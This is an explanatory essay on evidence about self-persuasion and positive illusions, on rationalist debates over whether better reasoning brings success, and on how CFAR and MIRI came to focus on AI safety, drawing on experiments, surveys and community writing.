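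The researchers rewarded accuracy with a lottery in which the chance of winning was one minus the Brier score, and in the online tournaments they varied the prize. Raising it from €5 to €50 did not change the gap in factual beliefs. The larger prize may have reduced the gap in confidence, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Experience reduced only the factual gap, which was about 4 points for the more experienced half of the debaters and 10 for the rest. The more experienced debaters were just as biased about which side would win.

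Adjudicators, who had no side to argue, answered the same factual questions in the online tournaments. Their average Brier score was 0.31, and the debaters' was about 0.35, a difference worth €2 when the prize was €50. Having a side to argue made the debaters less accurate, though some of the difference may be due to the adjudicators' greater experience. Both groups did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have earned 0.25.

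The adjudicators also predicted the bias, expecting a factual gap of 10.5 points in the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8. Debaters come from the same community and many probably know about the effect too, but they still showed it.

These findings are stronger evidence that persuading others changes people's beliefs than that the change makes them more persuasive. Debaters whose beliefs before the tournament happened to match their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators, but the link was weak and could easily be due to chance. Because these debaters already agreed with their side, the result also doesn't show whether talking oneself into a position makes one more persuasive.

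The bias could also be a by-product of preparing a case. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and if they forgot that they had searched harder for arguments on their own side, the balance of arguments would mislead them. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. A person could acquire a false belief this way without benefiting from it.

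### Replications and failures

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the debating data without collecting more. The main results held in every check. Controlling for beliefs at the start of the tournament, for example, reduced the factual gap only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. They could not reproduce the analysis of who won, because the original researchers had withheld individual marks to protect the debaters' privacy.

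Brunetti and colleagues also found that debaters arguing for a motion moved 9.3 points towards it, while those arguing against it hardly moved. This might mean that people talk themselves into proposals more easily than out of them. But the questions may have made the motions look good, which would exaggerate the first group's movement and hide the second's. The adjudicators' average fell between those of the two sides, which supports the second explanation.

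In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs negotiate over a fictitious lawsuit. People who knew which side they were on before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement and about what the judge would decide. According to a review of such studies by Schwardmann and colleagues, Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment with new participants in 2019 and found the same bias at about half the size. The table gives each effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

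| Experiment | What the participants judged | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, 1995 | Fair settlement; judge's decision | 1.09; 0.93 |
| Lawsuit, repeated in 2019 | Fair settlement; judge's decision | 0.65; 0.39 |
| Munich intelligence test, both samples | Own chance of being in the top two | 0.31 |
| Online knowledge test | Own score | 0.11 |
| Debating competitions | Facts; strength of own side; donations | 0.26; 0.23; 0.05 |

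The average effect at the competitions was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easy to sway. For one motion at the competitions, about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was three times the average, while for several others it was close to zero. An experiment on a single topic could therefore have found a large effect or almost none.

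In a related 2015 experiment, Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported that people adopt unflattering beliefs about others to excuse their own selfishness. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with more people and did not find this. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the other way. Such beliefs would excuse the believer rather than persuade anyone, so the result doesn't directly count against Trivers, but it does show that people don't adopt every convenient belief.

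### Confidence and status

Overconfidence could help people socially even if they aren't trying to convince anyone of a particular claim. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that others see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status, according to Scientific American. In one of their experiments, people prompted to think about gaining status rated their own abilities more highly. Overconfidence can also benefit people in Johnson and Fowler's evolutionary model, but in Anderson's research the benefit comes from how others judge them.

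Observers make similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that others overrated people who overrated their own ability at a task, and underrated people who underrated themselves. They interpret this as support for Trivers, but the influence could run the other way, as when a student comes to believe she is brilliant because her friends keep telling her so.

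The advantage may not last once others find out how good someone really is. Von Hippel and Trivers expect sincere people to suffer less when this happens, while the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. In a study that followed 894 Australian schoolboys for two years, boys who overestimated their athletic ability became more popular. Classmates can usually see how well a boy plays, so their popularity apparently survived some exposure, although the researchers didn't test this directly. Boys who overestimated their intelligence did not become more popular.

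Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better results in sport or schoolwork. This counts against the common belief that people should overrate themselves because it makes them try harder and do better. The evidence is not decisive, because the study did not assign the boys' confidence at random and could have missed a small effect. But if athletic overconfidence did help these boys, it did so by changing what their classmates thought of them.

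### From short tasks to careers

Short experiments are good at showing cause and effect. Because the debaters were randomly assigned their sides, their earlier opinions can't explain why the two sides disagreed afterwards. The experiments also show that a bias can appear within 15 minutes, before anyone has made a speech. They provide much less evidence about how large it becomes in someone who argues for the same position for twenty years. Schwardmann and colleagues followed their debaters only until the next day, and they describe the effect of long-term goals, such as those that come with belonging to a party, as an open question.

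The bias could grow over a career, as a lobbyist collects arguments for one side and meets mainly people who agree with her. It could also shrink, since a salesman who overrates his product will hear from dissatisfied customers, and the experienced debaters were less biased about facts than the beginners. If most employees of a campaign group believe in its cause, many of them probably did before they were hired, so a survey of the staff can't separate the effect of the job on their beliefs from the effect of their beliefs on their choice of job.

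Some evidence from working life fits the idea that people come to believe what they sell. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the same underperforming funds they earn commission for selling, and that people who worked in mortgage sales before the 2008 crash did worse than others with their own property. These people had much more than €50 at stake. But the advisers may just have been bad at choosing funds, for themselves as well as their clients.

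The benefits are even harder to extrapolate than the bias. The Munich employers met each contestant for a few seconds and never had to work with one. A real employer finds out whether the new employee can do the job, and an employee who overrates herself may accept work she can't finish. Von Hippel nevertheless told Scientific American that people whose careers depend on persuasion should convince themselves first. The experiments offer little support for doing this deliberately, since they found only a small gain in persuasiveness and didn't measure how the belief affected the person's later decisions.

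Members of a movement mostly argue for the same side, whereas at the debating competitions half of the debaters always had a reason to look for arguments against the motion. Many also had to argue against their own politics, and this seems to have reduced their political bias. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion rated the facts in its favour 4.6 points higher than other debaters did, but afterwards the difference was only 1.4 points. The gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides narrowed much less. This suggests that hearing opposing arguments can reduce a bias when people aren't defending it, though a two-day tournament can't show whether the same is true of people who have spent years defending one cause.

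## Studies of whether accurate thinkers do better in life

Researchers can't randomly assign people to hold accurate beliefs for decades, so they mostly study the effects on whole lives by comparing people whose beliefs already differ in accuracy. Psychologists and economists have asked whether people who see themselves and their prospects accurately are happier than those who don't. Rationalists have argued about whether studying rationality has made them more successful.

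### Positive illusions

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown challenged the common view that mental health requires seeing oneself accurately. They argued that healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate how much control they have and are too optimistic about the future, and that these mild illusions help them stay happy and cope with bad news.

Critics objected that many of the supporting studies measured how positively people saw themselves, not whether they were mistaken. Such studies often ask people to compare themselves with the average person. A woman who calls herself an unusually good leader may be right, and good leaders may have more to be happy about. To identify an illusion, researchers need an independent benchmark, such as a test score or the opinions of people who know her.

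Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, combined the results of 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. People with more inflated self-views reported being happier, more satisfied and less depressed, with an average correlation of 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If people were split into halves on each measure, about 56% of the more self-flattering half would be in the happier half, compared with 44% of the other half. The correlation was 0.20 in the 25 studies that used an independent benchmark, so real ability doesn't seem to explain it.

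A person who flatters herself may also exaggerate how happy she is. Replication Index, a blog that criticises statistical practice in psychology, raises this objection and notes that in one of Taylor's own studies, positive illusions did not correlate significantly with peers' ratings of mental health. Dufner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 when other people judged the person's well-being. The correlation was 0.25 in six studies, with 681 people, where the judges were mental health experts.

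These averages exclude a few studies because their method itself produces a negative correlation between overrating oneself and well-being. Suppose a man rates his own leadership at 7 out of 10. A friend who thinks highly of him gives him 8 for both leadership and happiness, so he appears to underrate himself by one point and to be happy. A more critical friend gives the same man 5 for both, so he appears to overrate himself by two points and to be less happy. Three studies subtracted other people's ratings in this way and also had other people judge well-being, and their average correlation was −0.17.

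Even with a good benchmark, a correlation between inflated self-views and happiness doesn't show that inflation helps. Suppose three women all score 100 on an intelligence test and guess that they scored 90, 100 and 110. If the first is miserable and the other two are equally happy, inflated self-views will correlate with happiness, although all the harm came from underestimation. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, therefore tested six rival hypotheses against one another with data from 2,823 people. How favourably people saw their own abilities usually predicted their adjustment better than how far they overestimated them. The researchers found little support for the idea that accuracy is best or that slight exaggeration is. This supports the critics of Taylor and Brown, since a favourable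 self-view can be correct, but it doesn't show that accuracy makes people happy.

Happiness might also cause the flattering self-view. In ten studies with 1,432 people, Dufner and colleagues found that inflated self-views predicted later well-being even after controlling for initial well-being, with a standardised effect of 0.14. This is better evidence than a single survey, though a cheerful temperament or good health could still cause both the inflated self-views and the well-being.

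Self-flattery helped people's relationships less. Strangers tended to like people who flattered themselves, but those who had known them for a long time liked them no more than they liked other people. People who exaggerated their competence and drive also seemed less warm to others.

### Financial forecasts and what followed

People's expectations about money are easier to check than their opinions of their own charm. De Meza and Dawson (2020), in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, used a British survey that ran from 1991 to 2009. Each year it asked people whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially a year later, and whether they had become better or worse off since the year before. De Meza and Dawson scored each answer as +1, 0 or −1, subtracted the reported outcome from the earlier expectation, and averaged these errors for the 1,601 people who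 had answered in all 18 years.

People whose expectations, on average, matched their results had the highest well-being. Well-being was 13.5% lower for the most optimistic and 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic. The pattern appeared in life satisfaction and in a standard 12-question measure of distress. De Meza and Dawson controlled for income, age, sex, education, marriage, children, employment, housing, smoking, region and actual financial outcomes. They suggest that optimists suffer repeated disappointment, that pessimists spend years dreading things that don't happen, and that both make worse plans.

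But a "realist" in this study need not be a good forecaster. A woman who wrongly expects improvement in each of nine years and wrongly expects decline in nine others counts as a realist because her errors cancel out. The finding is about people who lean towards neither optimism nor pessimism, and their forecasts could have little resolution, one component of the Brier score.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Depression makes people gloomy about many things, including money, so the pessimists' low well-being may have caused their pessimism. That explanation doesn't work for the optimists, but some other trait could make a person both too hopeful and less happy.

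Some of the harm that researchers attribute to optimism may come from low cognitive ability, which leads to bad decisions as well as excessive hopes. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) compared the expectations of 36,312 people in a later British survey with changes in their household income. People with the highest scores on tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning were 22% more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest, and 34.8% less likely to be optimistic. But they were also 53.2% more likely to be pessimistic, so low ability can't explain why pessimists are unhappy.

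Dawson's measure of error is rough. He counted income as unchanged only if it moved by 5% or less, after adjusting for inflation and household size. Most people said they expected their finances to stay about the same, and about 69% of errors came from these people in years when their income moved by more than 5%. Someone who expects little change and then gets a 6% rise may not think she was wrong.

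People who overrate themselves tend to have higher well-being, while those who are too optimistic about their finances tend to have lower well-being. These findings are compatible if errors do more harm when people act on them. Someone who overrates his sense of humour may never make a decision that depends on it, but someone who overestimates next year's income may borrow against it. This explanation fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which optimism is pleasant but distorts saving.

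### Decision-making skill and bad events

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff studied decisions more directly in 2007. They gave 360 adults seven kinds of task that tested, among other things, whether their confidence matched their knowledge, whether the wording of a choice swayed them, and whether they would abandon a plan that had already used up money. They also asked the participants about bad events that better decisions might have prevented, from letting groceries spoil to spending a night in jail. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer of these events, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for demographic background, cognitive ability and decision-making style.

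This suggests that decision-making skill is useful in ways that intelligence and social position don't explain. But the study combined calibration with several skills in making choices, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy alone. The bad events had also happened before the test, and they may partly explain the low scores, since people whose lives are in disorder may have trouble concentrating on a long test.

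### Can people get the benefits without the illusions?

Julia Galef, who co-founded CFAR, argues in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) that people can comfort themselves, stay motivated and impress others without deceiving themselves. Someone who has had bad news can make a plan to deal with it, or think of a consolation that is true. Entrepreneurs can take risks without expecting to succeed. Jeff Bezos told early investors in Amazon that they would probably lose their money, and Elon Musk thought his rocket company SpaceX would probably fail.

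Such people can be making a good bet. A venture with a 10% chance of returning thirty times the investment returns three times the investment on average, so its founder can pursue it while believing that it will probably fail. These examples show that great ambition doesn't require an illusion. They can't show that accuracy is the better policy, because they come from people who succeeded, and books seldom mention the realistic founders who gave up or went bankrupt.

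In discussing influence, Galef distinguishes certainty about the facts from a self-assured manner. A doctor, for example, can say calmly and clearly that nobody knows whether a treatment will work. The Munich interview experiment partly supports her, because the contestants' manner seemed to matter as well as the stated probability. But their manner apparently depended on what they privately believed, so some people may find it hard to look confident when they don't feel it. The advantage they would lose was small, however.

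### "It's not that great"

Rationalists have claimed that people can become more successful by studying how to think, which is a stronger claim than that accurate people do better. In the early days of LessWrong, some hoped for spectacular results. Scott Alexander, who later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, disagreed in *Extreme Rationality* (2009). He accepted that ordinary good sense is very valuable, and doubted only that formal techniques, such as those on LessWrong, would add much for someone already intelligent and scientifically literate.

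When a member asked readers to list what these techniques had done for them, only a few replied, and most of the benefits they listed weren't very practical. Alexander had gained a great deal of mental clarity but could think of almost no practical advantage. He guessed that the correlation between formal rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1.

He gave several reasons why better thinking might not lead to better results. People often know what they should do but don't do it, and more rationality will not help if they lack willpower. They also tend to think well about their own business, even if they are careless about politics or religion. Much skill is unconscious, so a pool player doesn't improve by studying calculus. Success also depends on many other things, including looks, social skills and luck.

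To test this on himself, Alexander spent a few days recording each conscious decision, whether a formal technique had a serious chance of changing it, and whether he followed his conclusion. He hardly ever used the techniques, and when he did, he often failed to act on the result. He acknowledged that one person's diary is weak evidence, but it suggests that such techniques have little chance to help with most decisions.

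One reader answered that intelligent people make many avoidable mistakes that take little willpower to correct. Some train for years for a career without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get a job. Others drive too close to the car in front but stay out of the sea for fear of sharks. This answers the point about willpower well, but it doesn't settle whether people need LessWrong to notice these mistakes.

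Alexander also objected to the demand that rationality bring success. He thought that calling rationality the art of winning trivialised the love of clear thinking that had brought most readers to the site, and made the site sound like a self-help cult.

Patri Friedman, another contributor, wanted practical results and thought LessWrong was getting in the way of them. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), he argued that the hardest part of achieving goals is directing attention to the right task instead of something more entertaining, such as a blog full of clever short essays. He thought the blog was worse than other entertainment because its readers feel they are already improving themselves, which makes them less likely to do anything harder. He proposed local groups that would practise specific skills under paid teachers, and said that a real rationality practice should feel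 more like going to the gym than meeting friends at a bar.

Friedman exempted people who read LessWrong for fun or to learn about particular subjects. His criticism therefore concerns instrumental rationality, since a reader could waste hundreds of working hours on the site and still come away with more accurate beliefs. His evidence was mostly his own and his friends' experience, along with research on how people acquire expertise.

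### CFAR's studies of its workshops

CFAR's four-day workshops were closer to what Friedman wanted. In 2012 the organisation tried to measure their effects with a small randomised trial, admitting 15 applicants and using 17 others as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Emotional stability and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can solve the problems they meet) showed significant gains, but the trial measured so many outcomes in so few people that some of these gains could have been due to chance.

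The trial, with groups of 15 and 17, was too small to show much either way. It had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average person above 84% of the others. Few four-day courses of any kind have an effect that large.

CFAR then chose a larger study without a control group, because random admission would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping some of them away for a year. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) reports that 196 people filled in a survey shortly before a workshop and 135 of them (69%) filled in another about a year later. An effect of 0.3 in the table would move an average participant to about the 62nd percentile of the original group.

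| Measure | Change in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
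| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 outcomes, 13 improved significantly, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant change. So participants almost certainly gave more favourable answers a year later. It is less clear how much their lives had changed, or whether the workshop was responsible.

The largest gains were all on questions that CFAR had written. Scores on established psychological scales changed by no more than 0.24. Keys warns that the workshops teach people to plan for obstacles and to treat their emotions as useful, so participants may have learned which answers sounded best. This concern applies to the two largest gains in the table. Income is less open to this bias, and it hardly changed, though a year may be too short for an effect to appear.

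Keys checked several other explanations, including that people who had gained nothing might have skipped the second survey. If everyone who dropped out had gained nothing, the true effects would be 69% of those in the table, or 0.31 for approaches to projects and 0.13 for happiness. But when CFAR pressed the people from two workshops until 88% had replied, their average gain was the same as everyone else's.

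Maturing with age could also explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Participants were 27 on average, and people of that age become more conscientious by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, far less than the 0.24 in the study. The gap between the surveys varied from about six months to a year and a half. If participants were just maturing, those with longer gaps should have improved more, but they did not.

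The timing check doesn't rule out the possibility that participants were recovering from a bad period. If people sign up when they feel stuck, many will feel better within six months whatever they do, with no further improvement after that. Keys asked five staff members whether participants tend to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. Their average answer was slightly toward a high point, but all five said they were guessing. A control group of people who had applied but not attended would have addressed this problem much better.

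The study provides almost no evidence about accuracy. CFAR also wanted to improve people's epistemic rationality, but Keys says this was not a focus of the study. Each participant answered the questions on cognitive bias only once, so that they couldn't learn the answers. Half answered before the workshop and half after. This made the samples so small that the survey didn't detect any overall miscalibration, anchoring or framing effect, so it could hardly have detected an improvement in them. On the logic puzzle, 34% gave the right answer beforehand and 43% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

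### Cryptocurrency and compound interest

A decade after Alexander's essay, the blogger Jacob Falkovich resumed the argument in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019). He credited rationality with large improvements in his finances, social life and mental health. Alexander thought a man with Falkovich's intelligence and motivation would have done as well with another philosophy of self-improvement.

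Alexander and Falkovich disagreed even about the same data. LessWrong had discussed Bitcoin in early 2011, when one coin was worth 91 cents. In a later survey of Alexander's readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made over $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C because it had identified an extraordinary opportunity early and taken so little advantage of it. Falkovich gave it an A because many of the 1,289 respondents from LessWrong were students or had joined too late, and he estimated that at most 1% of Americans had made as much as $1,000 from cryptocurrency.

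That comparison overstates the benefits of rationality, because LessWrong attracts young people interested in technology, who were more likely than other Americans to buy Bitcoin anyway. It would be fairer to compare its readers with programmers of the same age who had never read the site. Buying Bitcoin was also only one bet, and a single win is poor evidence of skill.

Falkovich's statistical argument is stronger. Among Alexander's readers, the correlation between income and having come from LessWrong was −0.01. When Falkovich raised the income of everyone from LessWrong by 25% in the data, the correlation rose only to 0.02. A few very large incomes account for most of the variation, so even a substantial benefit to a quarter of the readers barely changes the correlation. By his calculation, rationalists' incomes would have to triple to produce a correlation of 0.1, which Alexander had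 offered as a modest figure.

He suggested that people might improve by about 3% a year, which nobody would notice at first but would amount to 27% after eight years. Someone who began at 18 would be three times better off by 55. The survey therefore can't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but the 3% is an assumption, and the actual correlation was slightly negative. The comparison was also with other readers of Slate Star Codex, who may have picked up many of the same ideas.

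In a reply to the essay, Alexander said he objected less to modest claims than to the miraculous ones he had heard in 2009. But he doubted that one community could quickly find new ways to get money, romance or status, because people have wanted these things for thousands of years and anyone who found an easy method would have profited from it. Falkovich answered that few people have an incentive to help others find love, and that even dating apps earn more from customers who stay single. He also described friends of similar age and intelligence who picked shares by intuition and stayed in jobs they hated.

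Applied Divinity Studies (2020) sided with Alexander, arguing that an aspiring entrepreneur would learn more from books on business strategy than from abstract writing about rationality. The essayist still planned to keep reading rationalist blogs, for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Falkovich later concluded that rationality works mainly for people who seek it out, and that teaching it more widely would bring limited benefit. If so, it will be hard to separate the effects of the methods from the traits of the people who adopt them.

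Alexander thought rationality was more useful on questions outside everyday experience, such as philosophy or how to give to charity, where common sense is unreliable and fewer people have looked for answers. He also worried that pursuing practical success would make people less accurate. Advice about money and sex attracts charlatans because it sells, and people who believe a method saved them eagerly recommend it before checking whether it helps anyone else.

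## What the movement's organisations said they were for

On one account of the rationality movement, people who set out to improve human reasoning ended up campaigning for AI policy. Readers can compare this account with the statements of aims that the movement's organisations often published at the time. These statements are good evidence of what the organisations declared and when they changed course, but much weaker evidence of how anyone reasoned. Staff can promise to follow the evidence and then fail to, and people who describe their motives years later may misremember them.

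Yudkowsky helped to found MIRI in 2000, six years before Overcoming Bias and nine before LessWrong, so for him, at least, AI came first. This counts against the simplest account of the movement, in which it began with rationality and turned to AI later.

### Teaching rationality to help a cause

Yudkowsky explains the connection in *Rationality*, a 2009 essay on rationality as a common interest of many causes. He admits to "a not-so-hidden agenda" at LessWrong. He argues that some causes are hard to appreciate without thinking a little more clearly than usual, so they all benefit when more people learn to. His examples include atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, and he describes his own institute as an extreme case. After years of getting bogged down, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he stepped back from the problem of AI to produce people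 who could think about it.

This motive need not corrupt the teaching. If advanced AI is dangerous, people who reason well should be more likely to notice, and if it isn't, they should be more likely to find Yudkowsky's mistake. He expected his conclusion to survive better reasoning. But a teacher who is sure of a conclusion may start to judge his students' reasoning by whether they reach it.

His other writing from that spring had a broader aim. *The Craft and the Community* (2009), a series of essays on how to build groups that get better at reasoning, compares religion to a suffocated canary in a coal mine. Just as removing the bird wouldn't clear the gas, eliminating every religious belief wouldn't fix the weaknesses in reasoning that let such beliefs spread. The same point applies to AI, since persuading people to fear it wouldn't make them better at judging later questions.

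For its first couple of months, until the end of April 2009, LessWrong asked contributors not to discuss the Singularity or artificial general intelligence, so that these topics would not dominate while the community was establishing itself. MIRI hosted the site for a time as an introduction to the biases that matter for choosing charities and for making powerful AI friendly to humans.

Yudkowsky took up AI before rationality, but many readers came for essays about bias and learned later that he hoped they would think about AI. They might reasonably feel that the project had changed, although he had stated his motive in its first year.

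### A cause-neutral centre and its donors

CFAR began running workshops in 2012. Some of its staff wanted it to be cause-neutral, teaching people to reason without steering them to a particular cause, and Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith joined that year to build such an organisation. *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), by Anna Salamon, another co-founder and now the executive director, describes a different motive. She worked on CFAR, at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on the danger from AI a community in which they would feel less alone. She recalls that when she started that work in 2008, perhaps twenty people were doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs on it.

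Salamon later admitted that she had handled this difference badly, writing in a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016) that she "goofed this up", most notably with Galef and Smith. She blames poor planning and compares herself to someone who tells a friend a project will be ready by Tuesday and then doesn't finish it.

CFAR's income also came largely from people who wanted to advance a cause. Salamon reports that between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. Effective altruists paid for many of the workshop places, at $3,900 each, hoping to get better at doing good. Salamon was asking for money on new terms when she wrote this, so she had some reason to emphasise the contrast with the past, but her account is more credible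 because it doesn't flatter her.

Dependence on these donors gave the staff a motive to favour AI safety, but it doesn't show that they taught a slanted version of probability theory or told participants what to conclude. CFAR was also open about some of its wider hopes. One LessWrong member remembered its staff explaining at a 2014 effective altruism conference that they planned to bring together people who were rational, altruistic or competent, in the hope that each group's strengths would rub off on the others. That plan favours people who want to solve the world's problems, without specifying which problems.

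### "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting"

CFAR gave up general cause neutrality at the end of 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR cared especially about AI safety and would concentrate on the fairly small number of people working on threats to humanity's survival. She added that CFAR had been planning partly with AI in mind for some time.

She did not propose to recruit supporters. Her argument can be set out as follows.

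1. Making advanced AI safe is a research problem that nobody has yet solved.
2. No opinion that anyone now holds would solve it, however many people adopted that opinion.
3. Winning converts to current opinions therefore achieves little.
4. Researchers will make more progress if they get better at thinking, both individually and together.
5. CFAR should therefore teach general thinking skills to the people most likely to work on the problem.

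Salamon summed up the second step by writing that nobody "has copyable opinions that will get us there". She used the term signal-boosting for spreading one's opinions, which is usually called "raising awareness" or "outreach". She admitted that CFAR's staff were tempted to do this because, like everyone, they thought they were right. They would instead try to improve people's accuracy, which she called Brier-boosting, after the Brier score.

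Salamon's conclusion depends on her first step, that the main obstacle is a research problem. If the main obstacle were political, the number of supporters would matter much more. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, and 10 of them are pursuing an approach that could succeed. Recruiting another 100 people with the same mix of views would add 10 more. Teaching the original 100 to judge the approaches better, so that 30 of them choose a workable one, would add 20. But suppose instead that a bill has 40 supporters in a legislature of 100. It needs 11 more votes, and teaching the 40 to think more clearly won't supply them.

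She named three groups that CFAR hoped to train: AI researchers and students who cared about safety, effective altruists choosing careers, and rationality enthusiasts who wanted to understand how good thinking works. She jokingly asked people outside these groups whether they would rather have poor rationality skills themselves or "be killed by a scientist or policy-maker" who had them.

Salamon explained in a footnote that by "we believe" she meant CFAR was acting as though a claim were true, much as an organisation can promise someone a T-shirt without each employee promising it. She wanted staff to be free to believe whatever the evidence led them to, while outsiders could still predict what CFAR would do. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain, because an employee who decides that AI isn't very dangerous has also decided that her employer is working on the wrong thing.

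Some mathematically minded readers objected to the slogan. Jonah Sinick pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would mean becoming less accurate. He also thought the score treats small probabilities badly, and preferred a logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows both penalties for an event that occurs.

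| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001% | 1.00 | 13.82 |

The Brier score separates the first two forecasters by 0.11 but the last two by only 0.02, although one of those thought the event ten thousand times less likely than the other did. This matters for people who worry about rare disasters, because an estimate of one in a hundred and an estimate of one in a million can justify very different precautions. (Nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction, but the same difficulty arises with rare accidents that people survive.)

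Sinick's last complaint was that the Brier score depends on how one words a prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives a basketball player a 90% chance of making each of three free throws, and the player makes them all. Her three Brier penalties add up to 0.03. A second forecaster agrees with her but predicts only the combined result, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. His Brier penalty is 0.073, although both forecasters have the same total logarithmic score, 0.32.

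None of this affects the case for teaching people to think. Another reader, Sarah Constantin, said that helping people to find the truth without telling them what to believe was already called the Socratic method. A more practical weakness was that CFAR couldn't show it improved anyone's accuracy, and its study of workshop participants the year before had provided almost no evidence on the question.

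### Would the methods bend to the cause?

Several people told Salamon that they agreed AI safety was important, and that CFAR should stay neutral for that reason, because an open focus on AI might scare away participants who would otherwise come and perhaps be won over. One reader described the old approach as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", where x-risk means a threat to humanity's survival. But staying neutral in order to draw more people to a cause is not really neutrality. Announcing the focus at least let participants know what CFAR's staff hoped for.

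The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the early training camps in 2011. He argued in the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* that cause neutrality protects the methods being taught. He said that if the staff officially regard AI as the most important cause, and work and socialise mainly with people who agree, they will be tempted to discover and promote only ways of thinking that support that view. Students would then learn the best tools for becoming concerned about AI, which may not be the best tools for thinking.

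This could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose CFAR tries out forty exercises, of which twenty improve people's reasoning and twenty don't, and half of each group happen to leave participants more worried about AI. Staff who take this worry as a sign that an exercise is working will keep ten useful exercises and ten useless ones. They will also discard the other ten useful ones without learning that they were useful.

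The lawyer also doubted that CFAR would notice if it was failing. Anyone can check the temperature to track global warming, and people who work on nuclear proliferation can count the warheads they have secured. Progress on AI safety is much harder to measure, and mostly only experts can try. He asked how many of those experts would still be able to tell CFAR that it had failed if it had trained them and they had come to see it as a source of wisdom.

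The lawyer accepted special seminars for AI researchers but objected to raising AI's share of CFAR's effort from roughly half to all of it. He thought this would *increase* the danger from AI, because CFAR would miss techniques that people in other fields might invent. One reader answered that full commitment had benefits that nobody could measure by counting seminars, because people can plan together more easily when each knows that the others are committed to the same goal, and knows that they know it. Another thought the lawyer was underrating CFAR's achievements. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute had attended its workshops, and a conference the institute organised had led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. This is evidence that CFAR influenced people, but it doesn't answer the worry that a cause might distort CFAR's methods.

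Other critics worried about the effect on participants. A reader who shared Salamon's interest in collective reasoning feared that people would feel more pressure to accept that AI safety mattered, when they should be thinking it through for themselves. This reader wanted two organisations, one for rationality in general and one for AI. A former participant, also commenting on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, was sceptical of much of MIRI's work and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or "at least pretends to be separate".

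The lawyer expected to stop his modest yearly gifts. Another donor, who had held back before because CFAR seemed biased towards certain causes, now refused to give "even 1 cent" and offered to fund a neutral replacement more generously. Others said they would keep giving, and one was relieved that CFAR was being open about its goals. These comments come from a handful of people, so they don't show whether CFAR gained or lost money overall.

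### What Salamon promised

Salamon kept parts of cause neutrality. She promised that CFAR would try to give participants all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusion. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed, and let them develop their own arguments and values. It would also avoid any method "that would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

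A reader illustrated the first promise with a social democrat, Alice, whose libertarian friend Bob asks her about a government policy. She could answer in three ways: with only what supports her own view, with everything relevant that she knows, or with everything that someone with his assumptions would find credible. The reader thought Salamon was promising one of the last two, and the reply was that CFAR would at least seriously attempt it.

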